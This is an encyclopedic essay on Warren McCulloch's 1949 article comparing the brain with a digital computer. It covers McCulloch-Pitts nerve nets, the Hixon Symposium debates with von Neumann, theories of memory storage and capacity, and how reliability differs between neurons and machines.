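# Warren McCulloch's "The Brain as a Computing Machine" (1949) and the comparison of brains with computers

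## The 1949 article and its claim that nerve cells are digital relays

"The Brain as a Computing Machine" is an article by the American psychiatrist and neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch (1898–1969). It was published in June 1949 in *Electrical Engineering*, the magazine of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, whose members built power stations, telephone exchanges and, more recently, computers. Journal indexes list it as *The brain computing machine*, volume 68, number 6, pages 492 to 497. McCulloch claims that the human brain is a digital computing machine with about ten billion relays. The abstract is a little more cautious than the text, with the wording that the brain "may be likened to" a digital machine, whereas McCulloch writes in the text that it "is a logical machine", using "logical" to mean digital.

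McCulloch worked at the University of Illinois College of Medicine in Chicago and had come to the subject from philosophy. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, traces the idea to the 1920s, when McCulloch, by his own later account, was looking for a smallest mental event, a "psychon", so simple that it either happened or did not. In 1929 it occurred to him that nerve impulses are also all-or-nothing. He lacked the mathematics to develop this much until about the end of 1941, when he met Walter Pitts, a runaway of eighteen or so who had sat in on university logic classes without enrolling. Pitts moved in with the McCulloch family, and in December 1943 the two published "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity". The whole 1949 article is based on that paper's model of idealized on-off cells.

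McCulloch begins by noting that electrical engineers deal with either strong currents or weak ones. He groups brains with the weak-current systems, where only the information in the signals matters as long as the power supply holds up. He then describes the nerve cell as a relay, compares it with the vacuum tube and sketches the logic of relay nets. The rest of the article applies these ideas to memory, the recognition of shapes and chords, the trade-offs needed for reliability, and neurosis, which he takes to be a feedback loop gone wrong.

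McCulloch had already presented much of the article's content in September 1948 at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting on the brain and behavior at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena. The mathematician John von Neumann also spoke there, and his lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, compared computers with nervous systems part by part. McCulloch's talk, *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, has many of the article's arguments and some of its jokes, including the one that if it cost a million dollars to beget a man, a neuron would not cost a mill (a tenth of a cent). Physiologists and psychologists at the symposium raised objections to his claims, but the article gave engineers the claims without the objections.

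### The nerve cell as a relay

At the Hixon Symposium, von Neumann defined a relay as a device that responds to an incoming signal by sending its own, using energy from its own supply. The response must be strong enough to set off several more devices of the same kind. Telegraph relays, vacuum tubes and nerve cells all meet this definition. A nerve cell's energy supply is its metabolism. McCulloch called the brain "battery-operated, each relay having its own battery", with sugar and oxygen charging the batteries.

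At rest, the outside of the cell is positive to the inside by less than a tenth of a volt. If something makes a patch of the outside negative, current flows into that patch from its neighbors. This partly recharges the patch but turns the neighbors negative, so they draw current from farther along, and a pulse travels down the fiber. Each stretch of fiber adds energy from its own battery, so the pulse does not fade with distance. The pulse rises in about a tenth of a millisecond, and the fiber needs several tenths more before it can carry another. The thickest fibers conduct at about 150 yards a second, the thinnest at a foot a second. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out in 1952 which ions carry these currents, and McCulloch's outline of a self-renewing pulse remained valid.

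A pulse is delayed by about half a millisecond where the fiber ends on another cell, and one pulse is usually not enough to make that cell fire. Pulses from several cells must arrive within one or two tenths of a millisecond of each other. A signal to stop the cell from firing must arrive about half a millisecond before them. Since a big cell may have as many as a thousand endings from other cells on it, it fires in response to a particular combination of inputs. McCulloch's comparison depends most on this feature, because a relay that merely repeated its input would carry messages without computing anything.

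McCulloch calls the machine digital because its signals take only a few separate values, here pulse or no pulse. An analog device uses a quantity that varies continuously with what it represents, like distance on a slide rule. McCulloch favors digital signals on engineering grounds. Analog parts must be as precise as the answer they give, and even a beam balance hardly reaches the sixth decimal place. Digital parts need a precision of only about ten percent, because each relay sharpens the signal again, and adding decimal places only requires more parts. The natural measure for such signals is the bit, the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. Following the mathematician Norbert Wiener, McCulloch calls it a unit of information and describes it as the decision whether a relay is to fire in one relay-time.

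### Speed, size and power

McCulloch estimated that nerve cells are faster than electromagnetic relays, about as fast as thyratrons (gas-filled switching tubes) and about a thousandth as fast as vacuum tubes. Von Neumann had already given a calculation for the last comparison. A vacuum tube in a computer could switch about a million times a second, while a nerve cell needed at best a two-hundredth of a second to recover fully. That made the tube 5,000 times faster, but he reduced the figure to about 2,000 because tubes never ran continuously at that rate. The tube also took up about a billion times as much space and used about a billion times as much energy, so he concluded that it was less efficient than the nerve cell by a factor on the order of a million.

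Von Neumann attributed the difference in size between vacuum tubes and nerve cells to the depth of the space that controls the current. In a tube this space is about a millimeter deep. In a nerve cell it is the membrane, which he estimated to be a micron thick or slightly less. A thousandfold difference in length gives a billionfold difference in volume, and since the voltages also differ a thousandfold, the electric fields would be about equal. McCulloch repeats the claim about equal fields, but it is wrong because cell membranes are only about five nanometers thick, which makes the field across them about two hundred times stronger than von Neumann's figures imply.

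McCulloch and von Neumann both compared the brain with ENIAC, the US Army's electronic computer at Aberdeen, Maryland. McCulloch says it had about 10,000 tubes and no more relays than a flatworm, while von Neumann gives about 20,000 switching elements. It weighed 30 tons and used 150 kilowatts but, as von Neumann remarked, could handle only about 700 bits at once.

The article gives the wrong figure for the brain's power consumption. McCulloch says that the brain warms the pint of blood flowing through it each minute by one degree Fahrenheit. He correctly calculates this as a quarter of a kilocalorie a minute, but then converts it to "only 2.4 watts". A quarter of a kilocalorie is about 1,046 joules, which over sixty seconds is 17 watts, close to today's usual estimate of about 20 watts. The error may come from the online reprint, which also flattens exponents, turning ten to the tenth power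 into "1010". His Hixon paper gives the same quarter of a kilocalorie but no figure in watts. His claim that a brain in an epileptic fit uses 8 to 80 times its normal energy is less plausible, since eighty times 17 watts is nearly 1,400 watts, more than ten times what a whole resting body uses.

McCulloch writes that a tube computer with as many relays as a brain would need Niagara Falls to power it and the Niagara River to cool it. At Hixon he had said the same of a machine with only 10 million tubes, reasoning that tubes are a thousand times faster than neurons, so a thousandth as many could match a brain. ENIAC used 7.5 watts per switching element. At that rate, 10 million elements would take 75 megawatts, under two percent of the 4 to 5 gigawatts that the river's power stations can generate today. The 10 billion elements of the 1949 version would take 75 gigawatts, some sixteen times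 what those stations can supply. The 1949 claim about cooling holds up better, since a river carrying nearly 6,000 cubic meters a second could absorb 75 gigawatts by warming about three degrees Celsius.

| | Switching elements | Power | Power per element |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, von Neumann's figures | about 20,000 | 150 kilowatts | 7.5 watts |
| Brain, McCulloch's figures, corrected | 10 billion | 17 watts | 1.7 nanowatts |
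| Brain, current figures | 86 billion | about 20 watts | 0.2 nanowatts |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra processor (2025) | 208 billion | up to 1,400 watts | 7 nanowatts |

The current count of 86 billion neurons, also given by The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series on the history of technology, is well above McCulloch's. It is still within the margin von Neumann allowed when he said that the exponent was probably not too low by more than one. A single processor now has more transistors than a brain has nerve cells, and the billionfold difference in power per element has shrunk to about thirtyfold, although each transistor can switch millions of times faster than a nerve cell can fire. McCulloch wrote that engineers could not compete with nature until they could print cathode, grid and plate with films one molecule thick between them, and he thought the newly invented transistor was the most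 exciting parallel of the moment. He also saw why comparing only the number of elements makes the machine look more capable than it is. A transistor has one controlling input while a large nerve cell has a thousand, and it takes many transistors to do the work of one such cell.

### What a net of relays can compute

In the 1943 model time advances in steps, each as long as one synaptic delay. A cell fires if enough excitatory pulses reach it from the step before and no inhibitory pulse does. Take a cell C that needs two pulses, with one ending on it from cell A and one from cell B. Its behavior is then a sentence of logic with dates attached:

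C fires at time t if and only if A fired at t − 1 and B fired at t − 1.

If A and B each have two endings on C, C fires after either of them fires. If A has two endings and B's ending is inhibitory, C fires after A fires without B. By chaining such pieces, McCulloch and Pitts could draw a net for any compound sentence of this sort, and could write the sentence that describes any net without loops. Claude Shannon had already applied logic to relay circuits in 1938, but his circuits stood open or closed, and McCulloch and Pitts added the time subscripts. Piccinini points out that the method entered the design of digital computers through von Neumann, and engineers there call such pieces logic gates.

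McCulloch and Pitts had wanted to use their theory of nerve nets in psychology. One of their examples is an illusion in which a cold object can feel hot if it touches the skin very briefly. They drew a small net in which the cell for the sensation of heat fires either when the heat receptor fires or when the cold receptor fires once and stops. Two cold pulses in a row make the cell for cold fire instead. They offered this net as one possible mechanism and noted that others could also produce the illusion.

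McCulloch tells the engineers that relays that stay silent until something trips them provide only half of the logic. No combination of them can signal "neither A nor B", because when both are absent there is nothing to trip a relay. A cell that fires all the time makes this signal possible, because A and B can each block its effect. Scallops have such cells in their eyes. In people, he says, the constant background of nervous activity serves the same purpose.

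The common time step is the model's biggest simplification. McCulloch defends it in passing by saying that fast fibers generally join distant places and slow ones join near places, so distance has little effect on timing. His own figures make this doubtful. At a foot per second, a pulse takes about five milliseconds, or ten synaptic delays, to travel a millimeter and a half.

His largest claim for the model is wrong as it stands. He writes that he and Pitts proved that a nervous system, even one without loops, could "compute any computable number". The phrase comes from Alan Turing, who in 1936 defined a computable number as one whose digits could be written out by an idealized machine, now called a Turing machine. This machine has a limited number of internal states but an unlimited tape for reading and writing. A net without loops has no such tape. If the longest path through it crosses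 ten cells, its output depends only on the last ten steps of input.

Loops extend what a net can compute, but some tasks remain beyond it. For example, no net can tell, for runs of every length, whether a run of pulses has been followed by an equally long run of silences. A net of n cells can be in at most 2ⁿ different states, so among more than 2ⁿ runs of different lengths, at least two must leave it in the same state. It then gives the same answer for both, even when the silences that follow match only one of them in length. The logician Stephen Kleene settled the general question of what such nets can compute in a 1956 paper. According to Piccinini, Kleene found the 1943 treatment of loops obscure, started afresh, and showed that the nets are equivalent to what he named finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and no tape.

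McCulloch had stated the claim more carefully in the 1943 paper, where he and Pitts said that a net could compute every number a Turing machine can if it had a tape and the means to read and mark it. Without a tape, they said, even a net with loops could compute only some of those numbers. They called this "easily shown" and gave no proof. McCulloch left out the tape at Hixon, in the 1949 article and in a letter to a colleague, and Piccinini holds him partly responsible for the still common misconception that a net alone can compute whatever a Turing machine can. A person with endless paper comes closer to doing so, but the paper then supplies the unlimited storage that the cells lack. This limit doesn't distinguish brains from computers, since every computer ever built is also finite.

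Von Neumann instead took the model to end the argument that the nervous system does things no mechanism could do, because a finite net can carry out anything that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. Taken literally, this also goes too far, since the test for equal runs is easy to describe but no finite net can perform it. His reservations matter more. He thought that a full description of how people see one shape as like another might fill thousands or millions of volumes, and that the wiring of the visual brain might be the shortest description there is. When the physiologist Ralph Gerard pressed him, he said that a net designed from a list of everything the nervous system does would probably be much larger than the one people have, and might not fit into the physical universe. The 1943 result shows that relays can in principle do such things, but it gives no reason to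 think that the brain does them in the way the logic suggests.

### Digital or analog

Von Neumann also told the Hixon audience that living organisms are "part digital and part analogy" mechanisms, and gave the control of blood pressure as an example. A nerve carries the pressure reading as a train of pulses, which is digital. The muscles respond and change the blood flow hydraulically, which is analog, and the new pressure then acts on the nerve again. Hormones and other substances in the blood do much of the body's signaling without pulses. He granted that even a single neuron has continuous responses. A stimulus too weak to fire it produces a proportional response, and a somewhat stronger stimulus produces one that is no longer proportional but still varies smoothly.

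Von Neumann still described neurons as digital, and his defense of that description is better than anything in McCulloch's article. Like neurons, vacuum tubes and electromagnetic relays are continuous devices that respond smoothly over part of their range. Engineers call them all-or-none because they act that way under the conditions in which a computer normally uses them. Von Neumann applied the same standard to the neuron. He admitted that this brings in awkward notions of what an organ "appears to be intended" to do, and he called the digital neuron a working hypothesis that was not yet settled.

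But the neuron's normal conditions are exactly what is in dispute, as von Neumann's own account of the pressure nerve shows. Under high pressure the fiber may fire every 8 milliseconds, or 125 times a second, and under lower pressure every 14 milliseconds, or 71 times a second. He counted this as digital because each pulse is either present or absent. However, the interval between pulses shrinks smoothly as the pressure rises, so the digital pulses together form a signal that is analog by definition. McCulloch had conceded at Hixon that sense organs and muscles are "analogical", but he put it more simply for the engineers.

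Wolfgang Köhler, one of the founders of Gestalt psychology, raised a different objection. McCulloch held that a nerve impulse is a proposition, true if its proper cause set it off and false if something else did, such as pressure on the eyeball. Köhler replied that a proposition relates one thing to another, while an impulse is "a particularly lonely event". He said that only a neurophysiologist who knows the wiring could infer the earlier impulses from it. He proposed continuous electric fields in the cortex instead. In the 1950s, Karl Lashley and Roger Sperry found evidence against such fields when they put metal into the cortex of monkeys and cats without much harm to the animals' vision. Köhler's objection about propositions has held up better. Piccinini doubts that anyone today would defend McCulloch and Pitts's version of the idea that single impulses carry propositions.

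The argument continued at the Macy conferences, ten meetings on cybernetics that McCulloch chaired between 1946 and 1953. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, Gerard had remarked at an early meeting that the brain works much more by analog than by digital means. In 1950 he gave the group a paper on the subject, *Some of the Problems Concerning Digital Notions in the Central Nervous System*. Von Neumann was still undecided when he died, and *The Computer and the Brain* (1958) again describes some of the brain's processes as analog. In *The Analog/Digital Distinction in the Philosophy of Mind*, Epp (1993) separates the question of whether a digital computer can simulate the brain from the question of whether the brain is itself digital, which these debates tend to confuse. A digital computer can simulate anything that mathematics can model, "even a gust of wind", so a successful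 simulation of the brain would not make the brain digital. The brain would be digital only if it represented and processed things as a digital computer does.

Neuroscientists still accept the all-or-none pulse, but they have also found a great deal of continuous signaling. Rods and cones, the light receptors of the eye, release transmitter in amounts that vary smoothly with the light instead of firing pulses, and most of the cells between them and the optic nerve work the same way. Single cells also do more than add up inputs. In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from human cortical tissue and found branches of nerve cells that respond most strongly to inputs just above threshold and more weakly to larger ones. In their model, this lets one branch compute "A or B but not both", which no single McCulloch-Pitts cell can do. A year later, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London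 trained artificial neural networks to reproduce a detailed simulation of one cortical cell, and needed five to eight layers of units to do it well. A cortical cell still sends either a pulse or no pulse down its long fiber, as McCulloch said, but it is equivalent to more than one relay.

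## How the article explains memory, and how much a brain could store

McCulloch tells the engineers that a machine must have some kind of memory to compute as people do. In a net without loops, pulses pass through in a few steps and leave nothing behind. He therefore starts with the reverberating circuit, a closed chain of nerve cells round which a pattern of pulses keeps travelling after its cause has gone. He credits the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie with proposing such chains in 1930 and the anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó with proving in 1938 that brains contain them.

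McCulloch struggled for years to understand loops of neurons. He recalls in *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics* that around 1930 he was teaching that information flows through ranks of neurons, but he could not see how to join the last rank to the first. "One cannot be one's own ancestor," he thought. He had not yet thought of delay. If every cell fires one step after its inputs, a cell can help cause its own later firing without paradox.

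### Signals in a closed loop

The smallest loop is a single cell M that sends a pulse back to itself and also receives pulses from another cell, A. Either input is enough to fire it:

M fires at time t if and only if M fired at t − 1 or A fired at t − 1.

Suppose M starts silent and A fires once, at step 3. M fires at step 4, and its own pulse then makes it fire at step 5, step 6 and every step after that. If A had fired at step 7 instead, M would have started at step 8. At step 10, M is firing in both cases, and nothing about it shows which of the two happened. Substituting the rule into itself again and again gives:

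M fires at time t if and only if A fired at some time before t.

Without loops, the McCulloch-Pitts model can only represent statements about particular past moments. The loop lets it represent statements about "some" past moment, which logicians express with an existential quantifier. M now stores one bit and keeps it forever unless an inhibitory input clears it.

A longer ring can hold a pattern. In *Brain and Behavior*, a lecture of 1951, McCulloch described a signal "di-di-di-da" circulating around a ring of relays. The pattern keeps the form of the event but not its date, so it records only that there was some event of this form. McCulloch calls such a form an idea, or a universal, meaning what stays the same when a thing is met at another time, place, size or brightness. Some information about the date remains, as McCulloch had noted in *Machines That Think and Want*, a lecture of 1947.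 A pulse in a ring implies an event some whole number of circuits ago. In a ring of 100 cells with delays of half a millisecond, the event could have happened 50 or 100 milliseconds ago, but not 75.

In the discussion of McCulloch's Hixon talk, the psychologist Heinrich Klüver wondered whether a reverberating circuit could explain an observation by the neurologist Richard Brickner. When Brickner stimulated a spot on the inner surface of a patient's left hemisphere while she recited the alphabet, she repeated whichever letter she had reached. This is weak evidence for a reverberating circuit, because the repetition ended as soon as the current did, and such a circuit should have continued by itself.

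McCulloch treats every other kind of memory as a substitute for the loop. A phonograph record of "Yankee Doodle" also gives no date, but its grooves do nothing until a player turns them back into signals. A computer likewise has to write to its tape or punched cards and read them again, which he counts as closing a loop. Some of his readers were building machines with literal loops. EDSAC, a computer at Cambridge that ran its first program in May 1949, stored numbers as pulses of sound that circulated through tubes of mercury. McCulloch is right that a loop can hold whatever a record holds, but a record survives a power cut and needs no energy to keep, while a loop has to go on firing. In 1951 he acknowledged that a circulating memory needs as much energy as transmitting the signals does.

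The article describes other mechanisms for recognizing a shape whatever its place and size. Cells in the midbrain work out how far an object lies from the line of gaze and turn the eyes until that distance is zero, which centers the shape. Ears can't be retuned in this way, so for chords McCulloch proposed a stack of relay layers in the auditory cortex. Signals slant upward through the stack, and a relay fires only when a signal meets a pulse sent to its whole layer. Exciting the layers in turn moves the chord step by step along the scale with its intervals intact, and the sum over all positions is the same whatever the original key. A similar stack in the visual cortex would enlarge and shrink a centered figure. He thought the alpha rhythm, a voltage wave of about ten cycles a second, swept the excitation through the layers. The psychologist Donald Lindsley objected at Hixon that a flash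 of light stops this rhythm, just when the sweep should be active. The centering reflex is real, but physiologists have not found the sweep. From 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles, and later stages of the visual system gradually build up tolerance to changes in place and size.

### Three kinds of memory

McCulloch distinguishes three kinds of memory in people. The first is circling signals, which he thinks a brain can keep going for eight hours without much loss. The second is a trace that use leaves in the net, which makes an act easier when it has been repeated often and successfully. At Hixon he compared this trace to floodwater cutting channels that later water follows and deepens. The third resembles a series of snapshots, which fade little over the years even if the person saw the scene only once. He imagines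 the snapshots filed in the order they were taken, each with punched holes for pairs of opposites, so that a person can look one up by its holes or riffle through the stack. He says that in old age the brain stops making new traces and only the circling signals still work.

This division has lasted better than his account of the mechanisms. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his severe epilepsy. Afterward Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he could still keep a number in mind by repeating it. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that he also got better from day to day at tracing a star in a mirror, though he did not remember having done it before. McCulloch had guessed in 1949 that the snapshots lie in a small, deep part of the brain that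 alcohol destroys in Korsakoff's psychosis, another condition in which people stop forming such memories, but by 1951 he favored the midbrain.

### The dispute over loops at Hixon

At Hixon, von Neumann asked what evidence showed that the brain did not store lasting memories in loops. The neurologists he had met all seemed sure of this. He was inclined to agree, but with "a bad conscience", because he did not know why they were so sure.

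McCulloch first used a story to illustrate how much a loop could hold. A company director of more than 80 had spent eight hours in a board meeting, working out the sale of a complete railroad. Presenting all the details took over six hours, and the director then summarized them brilliantly in half an hour. He went back to his desk, answered two letters and told his secretary he felt he was supposed to have been at a board meeting. He never recalled any of it. McCulloch concluded that circling signals had held the director's memory of the whole meeting and had stopped when his brain turned to something else. The story shows that a person can use information for hours and then lose it, but it doesn't show what held the information. The papers and people in the room may have kept reminding him, or his brain may have formed traces that did not last.

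McCulloch's evidence against loops as a permanent store was that memories survive deep sleep, anesthesia and epileptic fits. In deep sleep, he said, only lower mechanisms such as breathing are active, and in a fit, waves of signals sweep through everything. Von Neumann asked whether silence on an amplifier proved that there was no activity, and whether a fit really reached every channel, since the body protects some of its parts. McCulloch said that this protection breaks down in a major convulsion. "It does not seem to for memory," von Neumann replied. Gerard said that he had never seen a completely silent brain, and McCulloch retreated to the claim that there are times when no signals are reverberating, which was what he needed to prove.

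Lorente de Nó, whose anatomical work had made the idea of loops credible, gave a different reason for doubting that they hold lasting memories. He argued that activity in a closed chain either spreads to more and more cells or peaks and dies away, so a loop cannot hold a steady state for long. He thought that loops carry what a listener is hearing, and that the memory is somewhere else once the speaker stops.

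Von Neumann then suggested that the store might not be in the neurons. People often recover languages and telephone numbers they seemed to have forgotten, so perhaps forgotten memories are only moved somewhere harder to reach. A brain that never erased anything would need a store much larger than its switching system, with bottlenecks where the two met. But recovering some memories does not show that none are ever lost. Lashley had found that a rat could keep its visual memories with any one-sixtieth of its visual cortex, as long as that piece included part of the area that receives signals from the eyes. He concluded that the same cells take part, in different combinations, in thousands of memories. This is hard to reconcile with a store in one place, but it is compatible with a store spread across the connections between cells.

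### Experiments on lasting and short-term memory

Later in 1949 the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb combined the two mechanisms in *The Organization of Behavior*. In his account, reverberation holds an experience briefly while the connections between cells that are active together grow stronger. These connections then preserve the memory without further activity. The chemist Linus Pauling had suggested at the Hixon Symposium that memories begin as electrical patterns and become material ones. McCulloch had also presented a rule there, devised by his colleague Jerome Lettvin, that was much like Hebb's. Under this rule, an input that is active at the same time as the cell it ends on will later be able to fire that cell.

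Experiments soon supported the two stages. Carl Duncan reported in 1949 that convulsive electric shocks impaired rats' learning if they came within 15 minutes of a trial, but not an hour or more later. In 1954 R. E. Ransmeier and Gerard cooled hamsters until they could record no electrical activity from the brain, and the animals still knew their maze after warming up. Surgeons who repair the aorta now sometimes cool patients to below 20 degrees Celsius. The brain's electrical activity usually stops at that temperature, yet the patients wake with their old memories. These cooling results are much better evidence than McCulloch's example of sleepers, and they rule out loops as the only store for lasting memories.

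Loops remain a serious explanation of short-term memory. In 1971 Joaquin Fuster and Garrett Alexander found cells in the prefrontal cortex and thalamus of monkeys that kept firing while the animals remembered where food was hidden. In 2017 Zengcai Guo, Karel Svoboda and colleagues showed that such activity in mice depends on a loop between the frontal cortex and the thalamus, because silencing either one made the activity in the other collapse. Large groups of cells in the loop raise their firing rates and excite one another, rather than passing a train of pulses round a ring as McCulloch imagined. In models of such groups, inhibition keeps the activity from spreading, which answers Lorente de Nó's objection.

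Researchers now disagree about whether the firing has to be continuous. Since 2008 some theorists have argued that brief changes in the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, can hold an item in memory while the cells are silent. In 2024 Matthew Panichello, Tirin Moore and colleagues found that the firing of monkeys' prefrontal cells reflected the remembered item only intermittently. During the gaps, they could still detect the item in the pattern of functional connections between cells. A year later Katarzyna Paluch, Jan Kamiński and colleagues recorded from the medial temporal lobes of epilepsy patients and found cells that kept firing even for items the patients were not attending to, the case in which silent storage had seemed most likely. Both mechanisms probably contribute, and how much each contributes may differ between brain regions and tasks.

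### Ten snapshots a second

McCulloch also estimated how much the snapshot memory holds. He assumed that people take about ten snapshots a second, or some ten billion in a lifetime. He gave the calculation in his 1951 lecture, rounding every quantity to a power of two: 8 snapshots a second, 64 seconds a minute, 64 minutes an hour, 16 waking hours a day, 256 days a year and 64 years.

2³ × 2⁶ × 2⁶ × 2⁴ × 2⁸ × 2⁶ = 2³³, or about 8.6 billion

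Ten a second over 70 ordinary years gives about 15 billion. Each yes-or-no mark can halve the number of candidates, so 33 marks can single out one snapshot among 8.6 billion, and 15 billion need just one more. This only works if every mark splits the file evenly and independently of the others. McCulloch admits that one would be lucky to pick such marks and thinks that people probably use hundreds. He allows each snapshot up to 1,000 bits, including its marks:

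10¹⁰ snapshots × 10³ bits = 10¹³ bits, or about 1.25 terabytes

The rate comes from John Stroud, a physicist turned psychologist, who described two experiments at Hixon. In one, people learned to tap a key ten times a second, with errors of about 2.5 milliseconds from one tap to the next. In the other, they matched a steady light to a flickering one. Above about eight flashes a second, the apparent brightness was proportional to the fraction of time the light was on, but at slower rates it was not. Stroud's results suggest that vision combines light over roughly a tenth of a second, but the experiments did not test whether the brain keeps each tenth of a second for life.

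Memory for pictures is good. In 2008 Timothy Brady and colleagues showed people 2,500 objects for three seconds each, and the viewers could later pick the object they had seen from a pair about nine times in ten. But three seconds is thirty of McCulloch's snapshots, and choosing between two pictures takes far less than a thousand bits. Riegler (2005), in *Constructive Memory*, collects evidence against faithful storage. Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin had a stranger ask passers-by for directions, then swapped the stranger for someone else behind a door being carried past, and about half the passers-by did not notice. In another experiment, 30 percent of people who saw a fake advertisement remembered meeting Bugs Bunny at Disneyland, where a Warner Bros. character would never appear. The unnoticed swap could be a failure to compare two stored views, but a memory of something that never happened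 can't be a snapshot. De Cheveigné (2025) proposes that memory keeps summaries and compresses them repeatedly to make room for new input. If so, multiplying the number of snapshots by the bits in each greatly overstates what remains in memory.

McCulloch says that 10¹³ bits is more than the number of connections between relays, so a brain could "solder in" the multiplication table but not its own snapshots. By his own figures the two numbers could be equal, since ten billion cells with a thousand endings each would have 10¹³ connections, though he gives the thousand only for big cells. Current counts contradict him. Bente Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated in 2003 that the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, has about 150 trillion synapses, fifteen times that total. By 1951 McCulloch had changed his mind and called the endings "numerous enough". He was right to exclude simple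 loops, which can hold at most about one bit per cell, so storing 10¹³ bits in them would take a thousand times as many cells as he thought a brain has.

### Von Foerster's molecules

Since connections seemed too few, McCulloch looked for something about the size of a protein molecule to hold each bit. He found support in *Das Gedächtnis* ("Memory"), a short book that Heinz von Foerster had published in Vienna in 1948. Von Foerster had trained in physics and, according to Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL*, was then working as a communications technician and radio journalist. He recalled in *Understanding Understanding* (2003) that he had come across the "forgetting curve" that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured with nonsense syllables. He expected memories to decay exponentially, with the same fraction disappearing in each period, but the curve flattened out. He decided that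 every test had also prompted some relearning, and a formula that included this fitted the data well. Large molecules change state at about the same rate as memories decay, so he proposed that each elementary impression lifts a molecule to a higher energy level and that forgetting is its fall back down. His publisher consulted the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who did not believe any of it but could find no mistake in the mathematics.

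Judging by his later account, von Foerster wrongly thought that Ebbinghaus had tested a group of volunteers on the same list over several days. Riegler points out that Ebbinghaus tested only himself and measured how much time he saved in relearning. Ebbinghaus also relearned each list after just one delay, so repeated testing cannot explain why his curve flattens.

McCulloch used the theory for a second estimate. If a trace has a half-life of half a day, and 10 million to 100 million channels can each write one trace every millisecond, then together they can write between 4 × 10¹⁴ and 4 × 10¹⁵ traces in one half-life. His own range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, and its lower end makes sense if the channels are idle most of the time. He found the agreement with his snapshot figure encouraging, but both calculations depend on guesses that could be wrong by factors of ten or more.

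He also saw that decaying traces alone could not explain memories that last for life. If every trace decays toward zero, their total does too. Something must therefore copy the traces before they vanish. He compared them to cats, which all die but "have kittens". He believed that protein molecules could copy themselves and estimated that this would take about 0.02 watts. In the same lecture he called the brain a 24-watt organ, which suggests that the 1949 article's figure of 2.4 watts has a misplaced decimal point. Biologists soon learned that genes are made of DNA and that most proteins cannot copy themselves. But the proteins at a synapse do wear out and need replacing within days or weeks, so the problem he saw was real. In 2024 Panayiotis Tsokas, Todd Sacktor, André Fenton and colleagues reported that mice keep month-old memories through a continuing bond between two proteins, KIBRA and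 PKMzeta. The bond can persist while new molecules replace old ones.

Müller writes that psychologists in Vienna received the book coolly, but it reached McCulloch through private channels, and he invited von Foerster to present it at the Macy conference of 1949. Von Foerster later gave up the idea of memory as a store. He argued that if the brain filed pictures, a demon would have to find the one of Uncle Joe, and the demon would need its own memory. McCulloch's punched marks partly solve this problem because they allow a search by content, but something still has to choose the marks.

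### Current estimates of capacity

Modern estimates differ by a factor of nearly a million, mainly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Bits | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| McCulloch, 1949 | 10¹³ | every snapshot of a lifetime, with none lost |
| Von Neumann, 1958 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | every impulse that ten billion neurons receive in 60 years, with none lost |
| Thomas Landauer, 1986 | 10⁹ | what people show in tests that they have learned and kept |
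| Synapse sizes, 2003 and 2015 | 7 × 10¹⁴ | the room available if every synapse in the neocortex stores information in its size |

The last row combines Pakkenberg's count with a 2015 finding by Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues that synapses in a rat's hippocampus come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, which gives 4.7 bits each. Synapses throughout the human neocortex may not have the same range, and many of them must serve perception and movement rather than the memory of events. Landauer's figure may also be too low, because tests miss much of what people know but can't report. Even so, the brain seems to have far more room than he thought people use. In 2024 Alexander Shapson-Coe, Jeff Lichtman and colleagues mapped a cubic millimeter of human cortex and found about 150 million synapses. At 4.7 bits each, these could hold about 700 million bits, more than two-thirds of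 Landauer's total for a lifetime.

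## Reliability, lost information and breakdown

The brain can renew the molecules that hold a memory, but it hardly ever replaces a nerve cell. McCulloch told the engineers that every nerve cell in a person's head is as old as the person. Jonas Frisén's group confirmed this for the neocortex in 2006 by measuring carbon-14 from nuclear bomb tests in the cells' DNA, though the hippocampus may be an exception. Nerve cells misfire and die throughout life, yet most brains work for decades without a serious breakdown, whereas one bad tube could spoil a result in a computer of 1949.

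### How often a relay may fail

At Hixon, von Neumann explained why computers tolerate so few errors. A radar set may also go through billions of steps to produce a result, but most of them repeat the same measurement, so a single mistake matters little. In a computer, he guessed, a single error in any of nearly 30 percent of the steps could ruin the result. A typical problem might take 10¹² steps, so the chance of an error at each step must be much less than 1 in 10¹². Engineers thought a telephone relay acceptable if it failed once in 10⁸ operations and excellent if it failed once in 10⁹. A machine built from excellent relays would therefore make about a thousand errors per problem.

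McCulloch gives the same limit of one in 10¹². He derives it from a machine of a few thousand tubes that may fail once in four hours, and adds that nerve cells are less reliable than the best relays. Von Neumann put the number of nerve-cell firings in a lifetime at about 10²⁰. Even if the cells were as reliable as excellent relays, a person would have about 45 misfires every second for 70 years.

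Von Neumann thought organisms and engineers treat errors in opposite ways. Engineers wanted to stop a machine at the first sign of trouble, because a machine that has begun to fail usually gets worse. They found the faulty part by repeatedly dividing the machine into sections and testing them, which works only if there is a single fault. They therefore made errors "as conspicuous, as disastrous, as possible", while organisms make them as harmless as possible and repair the damage at leisure. He blamed the difference on the engineers' ignorance and poor materials.

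McCulloch's example of a nerve that signals blood pressure by its rate of firing shows one way to keep errors small. Twenty binary digits can express any number up to about a million, while expressing it by a count of pulses can take up to a million pulses. But a lost pulse changes the count by only one, while an error in the first binary digit changes the number by about half a million.

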